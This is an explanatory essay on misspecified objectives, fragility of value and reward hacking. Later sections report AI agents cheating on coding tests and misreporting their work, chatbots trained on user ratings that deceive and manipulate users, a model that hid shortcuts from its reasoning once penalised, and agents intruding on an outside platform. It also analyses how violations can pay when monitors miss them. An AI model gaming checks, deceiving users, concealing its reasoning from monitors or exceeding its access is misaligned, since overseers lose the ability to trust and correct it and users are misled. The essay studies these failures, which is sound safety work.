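Each rerun of the pump starts from the same moment, so the futures it draws from may differ only through random events at the level of atoms. Readers disagree about whether such events could more easily set off a gas explosion or change a firefighter's mind. They might instead make the scanner falsely report that the mother is outside, which would also stop the pump from resetting. If the scanner fails once in 10,000 runs and a real rescue happens once in a million, the user will get a broken scanner about a hundred times as often as a rescue.

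### How complicated human values are

The claim that no short wish is safe concerns algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, but a one-line program can print it. A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

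Yudkowsky compares patching a wish to teaching a computer arithmetic by entering one sum at a time. A programmer who does this will never finish, but addition has a short rule, and anyone who finds it no longer needs the list. Yudkowsky argues that human values have no such rule. A person's brain is finite, so some finite program would reproduce all their judgements, but it would be long and wouldn't reduce to something like happiness or having descendants.

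*Complexity of value* distinguishes the claim that the right goal is complex from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI doesn't automatically do the right thing and could have a goal such as making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if the right goal were very short. Paperclip maximisers would then still be possible, but designers could avoid building them fairly easily.

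According to Arbital, values are hard to compress because they contain many independent parts, so getting one part right doesn't help with the others. For example, thirty independent yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers, and a designer who knows 29 of the answers has learned nothing about the last.

However, a subject with a long list of exceptions may still have a short description. Arbital describes how early AI researchers struggled to write logical rules for burglar alarms. An alarm suggests a burglar, but an alarm during an earthquake probably doesn't, because the earthquake can set it off. The special cases multiplied until researchers developed causal models, which handle them compactly. According to Arbital, anyone is unlikely to find an equally compact description of human values, but it suggests looking for safety properties that do have one.

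An objective's length is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. A photograph of a face can take up millions of bits that nobody has to type in. The complexity of human values is a serious problem for a designer who writes an objective by hand, but less so if the system can learn the objective from examples. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay explaining that it is about the values an AI would need to have and makes no claim about what an AI could understand.

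### Leaving out one thing

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that the future could still turn out worthless even if a designer wrote down nearly everything that people value. He expects almost nothing of worth in any future unless the goals that shape it have inherited human morals reliably and in detail.

His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Suppose 1,000 different experiences range evenly in quality from 9 to 10. Having each of them once gives an average quality of 9.5, while repeating the best one gives 10, so the mind would give up all variety for an improvement of about 5%.

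In another example, a mind values the feelings that come with making a discovery or helping a friend, but not the discovery or the help, so it produces the feelings directly. In the reverse case, a machine makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last case is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition, even though trying new things is useful. A maximiser explores only while exploring helps it achieve its objective, and then keeps using the best option it has found. People want novelty for its own sake, which he attributes to the way they happened to evolve. He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, and denies that he is simply prejudiced in favour of human ways of life. But he expects the wrong goal to produce something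 dull.

He claims that more than one omission would be ruinous, not that every omission would be. Whether an omission is ruinous depends on how values combine. In the recommender example, true utility was the sum of four features, and it still reached 14.14 out of a possible 20 under a proxy that drove two of them to zero. If true utility had been the product of the four, it would have been zero in the same state.

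Consciousness plausibly multiplies the value of other things, since a pleasure that nobody feels seems worthless. It is less clear that variety does, because many people would prefer replaying one wonderful day forever to an empty universe, even though the repetition would be an enormous waste.

### One wrong score on the railway

Cross and colleagues make the question of fragility more precise by asking how close an agent's objective must be to true utility to prevent a catastrophe, assuming designers can guarantee that closeness. They call the objective, which is a proxy for true utility, catastrophic if average true utility must fall to its lowest possible value as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. This must hold for every method of optimisation and whatever the probabilities of the world's possible starting states.

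In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a true utility between 0 and 1. The designers can guarantee that the agent misjudges at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If no state has a true utility of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists once $\beta$ allows one error. This proxy gives the worst state a 1 and scores all the others correctly.

One example is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Unnecessary turns slow the trains down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

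| What the trains do | True utility | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The harm done by the one wrong score depends on how hard the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues describe a "Boltzmann optimiser", which starts with a probability $p(x)$ for each state $x$ and shifts it towards states with a high score $g(x)$:

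$$\Omega_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

The number $k$ is its optimising power. The Outcome Pump would follow the same formula if the chance of keeping a future rose exponentially with its score. If all four railway states start out equally likely, the results are as follows:

| Optimising power $k$ | Chance of a crash | Average true utility | Average true utility if every score were correct |
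|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

With the wrong score, a weak optimiser does about as well as one that sets the switches at random, while a strong one crashes the trains nearly every time.

The guarantee is much harder to provide for larger railways. Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, and the designers would have to rule out an error in every one.

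It helps if people regard some states as perfect. Suppose a clear run for both trains were worth 1, the maximum score. An agent that wrongly gave the crash a 1 would only rank it equal with the clear run, and some optimisers would choose the clear run. To make disaster certain, a proxy would have to score the perfect states wrongly as well as the worst one. If 10 states out of 100 are perfect and true utility takes at least three different values, that requires 11 errors. The protection is limited, because an agent with a single error might still break the tie in favour of the crash.

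### A spike that tests miss

The continuous model has infinitely many states, and true utility changes smoothly from one to the next. Cross and colleagues suppose that testers sample states at random, and that designers can guarantee that the agent's proxy score differs from true utility by more than $\alpha$ in less than a fraction $\beta$ of the samples. For any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, there is a catastrophic proxy that meets this guarantee.

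The proof constructs one by trimming the top of the true utility function slightly, so that no state scores quite 1, and then adding a thin spike, reaching 1, at the worst state. It also trims the bottom and adds a spike down to 0 somewhere else, so that the scores still cover the whole scale. The spikes can be made thin enough to satisfy the guarantee, but the worst state now has the highest score, and a strong enough optimiser will end up there.

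If the states lie along a line of length 1 and the upward spike is a billionth wide, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. When states can vary in many ways, random tests can easily miss a much wider spike. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.1 fills about one four-billionth of the volume.

Random tests are a poor guide to what the agent will do because it seeks the highest score rather than visiting states at random. Testers who already knew the worst state could check it directly, which would rule out a complete catastrophe. But Cross and colleagues point out that some proxies would pass this check and still lead to states almost as bad.

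All this concerns which proxies exist, not how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked function isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the guarantee is strong. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible objective. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make any particular function look as likely or unlikely as one wants.

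### All the right features at the wrong prices

A proxy that rises with every feature people care about can still weigh them badly. Cross and colleagues proved that maximising such a proxy may lead to the worst point on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no feature can increase unless another falls. But the result is always on that frontier.

In their restaurant example, better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Here is a simple case in which an objective rewards satisfaction and still ends up with none of it. Let $m$ be the number of meals and $s$ be satisfaction, in suitable units, with neither below zero and

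$$m^2 + s^2 \le 100.$$

If people value $m + s$, the best feasible state has about 7.07 of each, for a total of 14.14. Suppose the agent maximises $m + s^2/40$ instead. More satisfaction always raises this score, but the first few units raise it very little. The balanced state scores 8.32, while ten units of meals and no satisfaction gets the highest available score, 10, so the agent serves as many unsatisfying meals as it can.

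People would value that outcome at 10, about 29% less than what they could have had. A proxy of this kind can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state lies on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that this can happen, but only if the feasible set has a rather unnatural shape. Naming all the features therefore limits the damage, though the limit depends on how bad the worst state on the frontier is.

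A similar difficulty arises in Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. According to Cross and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in this setting and found essentially no unhackable pairs of reward functions. A designer can therefore almost never count on it being safe to replace one reward function with another.

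### Close on average or close everywhere

The results for the railway and the spike rely on an objective that is right about most states and badly wrong about a few. Suppose instead that the agent's score $g$ is never more than $\alpha$ away from true utility $f$ in any state. Let $x_g$ be the state the agent chooses and $x_f$ be the best state. Then

$$f(x_g) \ge g(x_g) - \alpha \ge g(x_f) - \alpha \ge f(x_f) - 2\alpha.$$

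The middle step holds because the agent chose the state with the highest $g$. So maximising the proxy leaves people at most $2\alpha$ worse off than the best available state would, however powerful the agent is. If the railway agent's scores were never off by more than 0.05, the state it chose would always be worth at least 0.8 to people, so it could never choose the crash. An objective can therefore be safe to maximise even if it has small errors everywhere, but a single large error in a state nobody checked can make maximising it disastrous.

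People disagree about how much the fragility of value matters for systems that learn. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that each example in *Value is Fragile* removes one component of human values completely. She thinks we can learn little from these examples about smaller errors, which seem more relevant to a system that has learned from a large amount of data.

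Grace compares human values to human faces. One could call faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks typical. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values might forget boredom. But a model trained on photographs of faces hardly ever makes this kind of mistake. Grace recalls seeing one generated face made of neon green goo, and guesses that developers could make such failures very rare if they cared to.

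Grace also argues that human values are more like a region than a single point. People would probably still disagree after unlimited reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fall within that region would be no worse, on average, than some other human deciding the future. The important questions are then how close an AI's values get and how close they need to be, and she says that nobody knows the answer to the second. She asks for a concrete example of a utility function that would be disastrous even though it is close enough to a human one that an AI would acquire it after plenty of training.

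The spiked function meets half of that request. It is disastrous despite being extremely close to true utility by the testers' measure, but nobody has shown that training would produce it.

The weak point in the analogy with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser would look for the one image that scores highest as a face. When researchers search without restrictions for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get something that looks like noise. A system could therefore draw excellent faces nearly every time and still give a very high score to an image that looks nothing like a face, which only a determined search would find. Grace partly answers this objection by doubting that the most useful AI systems will be anything like perfect maximisers. She also accepts that her argument doesn't cover a system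 that pretends to share its designers' goals during training, since its real goals could be almost anything.

### Other people's values

In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) sets out what he regards as the nearest thing to a formal argument for fragility. The argument starts from the extremal form of Goodhart's law, which says that two utility functions that agree fairly well over ordinary states stop agreeing over the vastly larger range of states that extreme optimisation searches. The state that scores highest on the wrong function is then no better, by the right one, than a state picked at random.

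Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because its defenders still have to say when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notes that nothing in it is specific to AI, so it should apply to other people too. Some of his friends would be happy with the endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life in a machine that simulates good experiences. If those ideals destroy all value, the argument implies that those friends are as dangerous as paperclip maximisers.

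People who want to maximise happiness and people who want to minimise suffering often agree about everyday cases. Given unlimited power, though, the happiness maximisers might fill the universe with bliss, while the suffering minimisers might prefer it empty. If any difference in values made someone unsafe to trust with that much power, it would be unsafe to trust anyone except oneself at this exact moment, since even reading a book might change one's values slightly.

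Carlsmith thinks many people would produce far better outcomes than paperclips. If he is right, either the general argument is mistaken or people resemble one another in some way that keeps it from applying to them. He leaves open which explanation is correct, though the answer would help show how far the argument applies to various kinds of AI.

Carlsmith takes a different approach in a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which he wrote shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic. He accepts for the sake of argument that optimising a slightly wrong long-term goal extremely hard leads to a world with almost no value, but denies that designers have to build a system that does this. He argues that they need an AI that follows instructions safely and, most importantly, rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

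A rule of this kind applies to the action itself. An AI with a rule against lying checks whether it is about to lie. It doesn't try to minimise the total number of lies, so it will refuse to lie now even if that leads it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith argues that because the AI isn't maximising anything when it follows the rule, its version of the rule can be somewhat wrong and still work. He compares this to an image classifier that recognises cats in a strange way. Specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool the classifier, but it may still be reliable enough on the pictures it actually receives.

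An AI that obeys a rule against certain actions may still pursue an ambitious goal in ways the rule allows. Carlsmith thinks this problem, called the "nearest unblocked strategy", may be the most central worry about his approach. For example, an AI told to make money without lying might find a plan that involves no lies, at least as it understands the word, but does just as much harm.

This problem is more serious when more harmful plans are available. Suppose each plan has a 99% chance of falling under some rule, independently of the others. The chance that the rules cover every plan is about 82% with 20 plans and about 0.004% with 1,000. Carlsmith therefore wants designers to limit what an AI is able to do as well as what it is willing to do. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, and thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on the alien motives of AIs smarter than people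 to keep them from seeking power.

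## What trained AI systems do with features their reward ignores

Dantzig's diet program searched directly for the best answer to the problem he gave it. Developers build most current AI systems with reinforcement learning instead. They have a neural network attempt a task many times, give each attempt a number called a reward, and adjust the network so that it makes high-reward attempts more often. The reward serves as the objective during training, but the trained system doesn't necessarily maximise it.

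### Selected by reward, or seeking it

A simplified model of training shows what happens to a feature that the reward ignores. Suppose a model gives response $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and receives reward $R(x)$, and the average reward is $\bar R$. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes each probability by

$$\Delta \pi(x) = \eta\,\pi(x)\,(R(x) - \bar R),$$

so responses that beat the average become more likely. Now let $p$ be the share of responses with some unmentioned feature, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average rewards of responses with and without it. Adding up the changes gives

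$$\Delta p = \eta\,p(1-p)(a-b).$$

For example, a coding model might initially leave comments out of 10% of its programs. The reward is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Programs without comments pass 60% of the time and programs with them pass 55%, perhaps because comments use up some of the limited space. With $\eta = 0.1$, the share of uncommented programs rises from 10% to 50% in about 440 steps, and to 90% in another 440.

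An ideal maximiser would drop the comments at once, however small the advantage. Training takes longer when the advantage is smaller. If the gap in pass rates were half a point instead of five, the same change would take ten times as long, and the developers might stop training before it was complete. If there were no gap, the comments would not affect the reward and their share would change only by chance, so the model would mostly behave as it did before. Training also can't select something the model never produces, because $p$ is then zero.

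In real networks, an adjustment that makes one response more likely also affects many others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

This calculation doesn't require the model to want reward, or even to have any notion of it. The model may just have learned a habit of writing bare code. Alex Turner makes this distinction in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents. A later note limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's behaviour directly, much as in the formula above.

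A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The two views may be compatible. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the highest seeks predicted reward by design, whereas a policy-gradient model may or may not learn to do so.

The difference hardly matters on a familiar task, since selection alone is enough to remove the comments. It matters more when conditions change, because a model with a learned habit may keep the habit where it brings no reward, while a model that seeks reward would look for whatever brings the most under the new conditions.

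The evaluation organisation METR notes in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, so when they cheat there, it is probably because cheating earned reward in training. Some later behaviour looks more like seeking reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation that August found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. But investigating the scoring could itself be a habit that earned reward in training, so even this case doesn't settle whether the agents were seeking reward or repeating a trained habit.

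### Robots, boats and traffic

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. The arm raised the underside by flipping the block over instead of lifting it.

A robot arm was rewarded for the height of a block's underside, which was a faulty measure of lifting. The arm flipped the block because that raised the score with less effort than a proper lift. The reward left out the block's orientation, which flipping pushed to one end of its range, much as happened with salt in Dantzig's diet.

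*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a system trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing the race. The system found a lagoon where the boat could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the system still scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

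The reward left out finishing the race, so the system gave that up to spend more time collecting points in the lagoon. It settled on an intermediate lap time, because a faster lap would bring the boat back before the targets had reappeared and a slower one would waste time. METR points out that the system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known that its designers would dislike what it was doing.

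*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested agents with faulty rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and pandemic response. It varied the agents' ability by changing things like network size and training length. More capable agents often got a higher stated reward and a lower true one. In some cases, agents past a certain level of ability switched to a different strategy, and true reward dropped sharply.

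In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled some self-driving cars that had to merge onto a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks learned to hold their own cars back so that the other traffic could keep moving fast.

Some made-up numbers show why an agent rewarded for average speed might stop a car from merging. Suppose 20 cars are doing 30 metres a second on a one-kilometre stretch, and one more car wants to join. If it merges, everyone slows to 25 metres a second, and each journey takes 40 seconds. If it stops on the slip road, the average speed is higher, at 28.6 metres a second, but if it waits there for ten minutes, the average journey takes about 60 seconds. Average speed is a faulty measure of journey time, and the agent raises it by making one driver wait.

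Judging by the numbers, the switch can be sudden because stopping halfway down the slip road and then merging badly may score worse than either strategy done well. An agent that can't yet coordinate a blockade therefore has no reason to move towards one. Its behaviour looks fine until it can coordinate one, so tests on a weaker agent would have given the designers little warning.

### When the score rises and quality falls

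Language models often learn from a reward model's prediction of how much people would like each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as optimisation raises that predicted score. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models.

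The true score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. When the system simply generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score, the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

When it used reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted was

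$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast optimisation helps at the start and $\beta$ is how quickly the benefit wears off. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

For the first method, $d^2$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it's easy to work out an example. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the results are:

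| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The predicted score keeps rising down the whole table. A developer who looked only at that score would generate 60,000 answers, pick the top-scoring one, and get a worse answer than the top-scoring of 16. Gao and his colleagues found that larger reward models trained on more data gave better curves. Their experiment can't reveal mistakes that real people make, because a model supplied the "true" preferences.

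Answer length is the best-known feature that preference training changes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that, in the three settings they studied, training raised the reward model's score largely by making answers longer. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training.

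*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) describes a similar bias in a test where one language model judges the answers of others. When a model's answers were compared with its own ordinary answers, they won 22.9% of the time if it had been told to be concise and 64.3% if it had been told to give detail.

The main fault here is that the reward uses length as a measure of quality. The reward also leaves out the reader's time, so training uses up more of it to get a higher score. Length could settle at an intermediate value if raters eventually tire of long answers, or it could rise to the limit on how much the model can write.

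MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) summarises an account, published by OpenAI in April 2026, of several models that became fixated on goblins and other mischievous creatures. A small error in the reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures, so models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those outputs to train new models, which created a feedback loop. If the reward model had ignored goblins, outputs with and without them would have tied, and goblins would presumably have stayed about as rare as before.

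### The language of a model's reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes an unusually clear example of a reward that leaves features out. The company trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for correct final answers and another for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Nothing else about the reasoning affected the reward.

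The model's accuracy on problems from a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly worsened performance.

If the language of the reasoning had been a pure tie, fixing it should have caused no loss. The slight loss suggests that language was a weakly traded resource, perhaps because some steps were easier for the model to get right in one language than in another. This evidence isn't conclusive, because any second reward also pulls training in another direction, and the mixing might have begun as random drift between languages the model already knew.

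OpenAI's o3 shows a similar but milder effect. METR found o3's written reasoning clear enough to reveal cheating, but terse and often not in complete English sentences. Short notes may leave more room for work that helps with the answer. People who rely on reading the reasoning would prefer full sentences, but their preference affects the model only if something in training rewards them.

### Rewards from users

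Companies can also train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had another language model play the user and rate the conversations. In each round, they trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

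The users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice about trying something harmful, or the chatbot's opinion on politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot began to behave harmfully. It encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. It also learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

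The chatbot's reward left out users' welfare, and the chatbot sacrificed it to gain approval. The false bookings are closer to faulty measurement, because a user who can't tell that the trip was never booked gives a thumbs up.

In another version of the personal-support setting, only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these vulnerable users from clues about their character, and it targeted them while treating nearly everybody else properly. Treating everyone properly would have lost some approval from the 2%, though far less than the chatbot would have lost from the other 98% by treating everyone badly. Training found the targeted strategy even though its advantage in average reward was tiny.

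Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of making them, with lines such as "Are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" As with the Outcome Pump, ruling out one rewarded behaviour left another available.

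The researchers also let some of the trained models reason in private before answering. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even in conversations designed to make that very hard to argue. It is therefore poor evidence that the model was seeking approval, and may only be evidence that training had selected the advice and the justifications came with it.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of the settings unrealistic. But a milder version happened to real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered people too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been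 limiting flattery.

### Coding agents and their tests

Programming tasks are easy to reward automatically, because a computer can check whether code passes its tests. The reward usually omits how the agent got the code to pass. An agent might write a correct program, find the expected answers somewhere, or interfere with the software that does the checking. The last two give up honest work, and interfering with the checking also exploits faulty measurement.

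METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in around 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the agent could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the agent the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

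Plain instructions did little to stop o3 from cheating. MIRI reproduces METR's figures for one task, where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so that difference is three runs and could easily be chance. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. After one of o3's hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

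*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by altering the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. An agent that follows the description must fail these tests, so every pass counts as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version built from real software problems. The fault here is in how success is measured, since the tests are wrong.

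Instructions had more effect in *ImpossibleBench* than METR had found. Telling the agent to stop and report any contradiction cut GPT-5's cheating on small, self-contained problems from most tasks to about 1%, though it helped much less on larger problems. The two studies used different models and different instructions. An agent told to stop and report has something acceptable to do when it can't succeed, whereas an agent told only not to cheat may be unable to finish its task honestly.

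Tests can also be correct but incomplete. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, ranging from a small data-reading program to an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the written specification also required. For a database, the visible tests might check three kinds of query one at a time, and a hidden test might combine all three.

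The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests and often did much worse on the hidden ones. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the system searched for solutions. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on some projects over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Letting the agents search for longer didn't close the gaps and sometimes widened the largest ones.

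Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. The term fits one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which simply stored the answers to the visible tests. But an agent can also fail to make the parts of an operating system work together because it is difficult. Difficulty explains the stronger models' smaller gaps at least as well as reward hacking does. Code length also accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Either way, the visible tests don't check whether the features work together, and this suffers because effort spent on it can't raise a visible score that is already near its maximum.

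It is generally hard to judge what an agent was trying to do. METR used two methods to find suspicious runs, and each missed some that the other caught. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a known loophole in each of 89 coding tasks, so that software can detect whether an agent uses it.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed the loopholes instead, by cutting off the internet and deleting every trace of the official fixes. The study gave Claude Opus 4.8 and several Chinese models three attempts at each of 20 difficult problems from three large software projects. Nearly all the models still searched for the answers, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and mostly on the hardest problems.

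Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers had leaked. The habit persisted where it earned nothing, as selection by reward would predict. But the models didn't know the search would fail, so an agent seeking a high score might well have searched too. Some of what Gui counts as cheating, such as checking which software is installed, could be ordinary troubleshooting.

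The problem didn't fade steadily as models improved. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its usual software. In one case the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. More recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news if they are cheating less, but METR had warned in 2025 that a fall in obvious cheating would call for closer checks, because training against detectable cheating may favour cheating that people can't detect.

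### A penalty on the written reasoning

Google later reported an accidental experiment on this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The measurements come from a small run that wasn't part of any released model.

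During training, the model's use of words associated with such shortcuts fell by 61%, while features that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

The 61% is a fall in the use of certain words, and the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed may have fallen much less. Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 silent and 888 open. If the total rose by 26%, in line with the tell-tale features, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 silent and 801 open. On that assumption, the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled and the number of open ones fell by only about a tenth.

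Admitting to a shortcut normally makes little difference to the model's reward, because it neither helps nor hurts the final answer. The penalty for talking about shortcuts meant that the model could gain reward by being less frank. The penalty was also a faulty measure, because it used talk about shortcuts as a proxy for taking them.

A penalty aimed at the shortcuts themselves can have a similar effect if the monitor misses some of them. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives. If breaking a rule adds $g$ to the expected reward, and a monitor catches it with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $c$, breaking the rule pays whenever

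$$g > qc.$$

Suppose a violation gains the model 0.5 reward and being caught carries a penalty of 1. A monitor that catches 80% of violations then makes them lower the model's expected reward. If the model learns to hide violations so well that the monitor catches only 20%, they raise its expected reward again. Doubling the penalty wouldn't reverse this, and it would give the model more to gain from hiding.

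Google cites its accidental run to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. METR had suggested using a monitor instead to find the loophole, then repairing the scoring so that the shortcut no longer earns reward. That makes $g$ zero, at least for the loopholes somebody finds.

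## Whether a system that understands people fills the gaps as they would

People who order a coffee don't usually ask for a clean cup. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that research on communication and linguistics treats such omissions as a common feature of human language. According to *TestJack* (2026), an audit of the tests that researchers use to grade coding agents, people who write programming tasks also routinely omit whatever they expect any reader to infer. This practice follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is roughly to say as much as the listener needs and no more.

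A machine that correctly inferred what people want but haven't specified wouldn't need a complete objective. Language models now understand ordinary requests very well, so unmentioned features may be much less of a problem than they used to be.

### How people complete a contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function with a contract. Economists' ideal is a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall far short of this. A buyer and a farmer might agree on 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither means that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

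People leave contracts incomplete partly because they can't foresee everything, and partly because thinking about unlikely events isn't worth the effort. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. The parties may also prefer to settle a question later, when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think most of these reasons apply to reward functions too, so they see misspecified rewards as routine, not as a sign of poor engineering.

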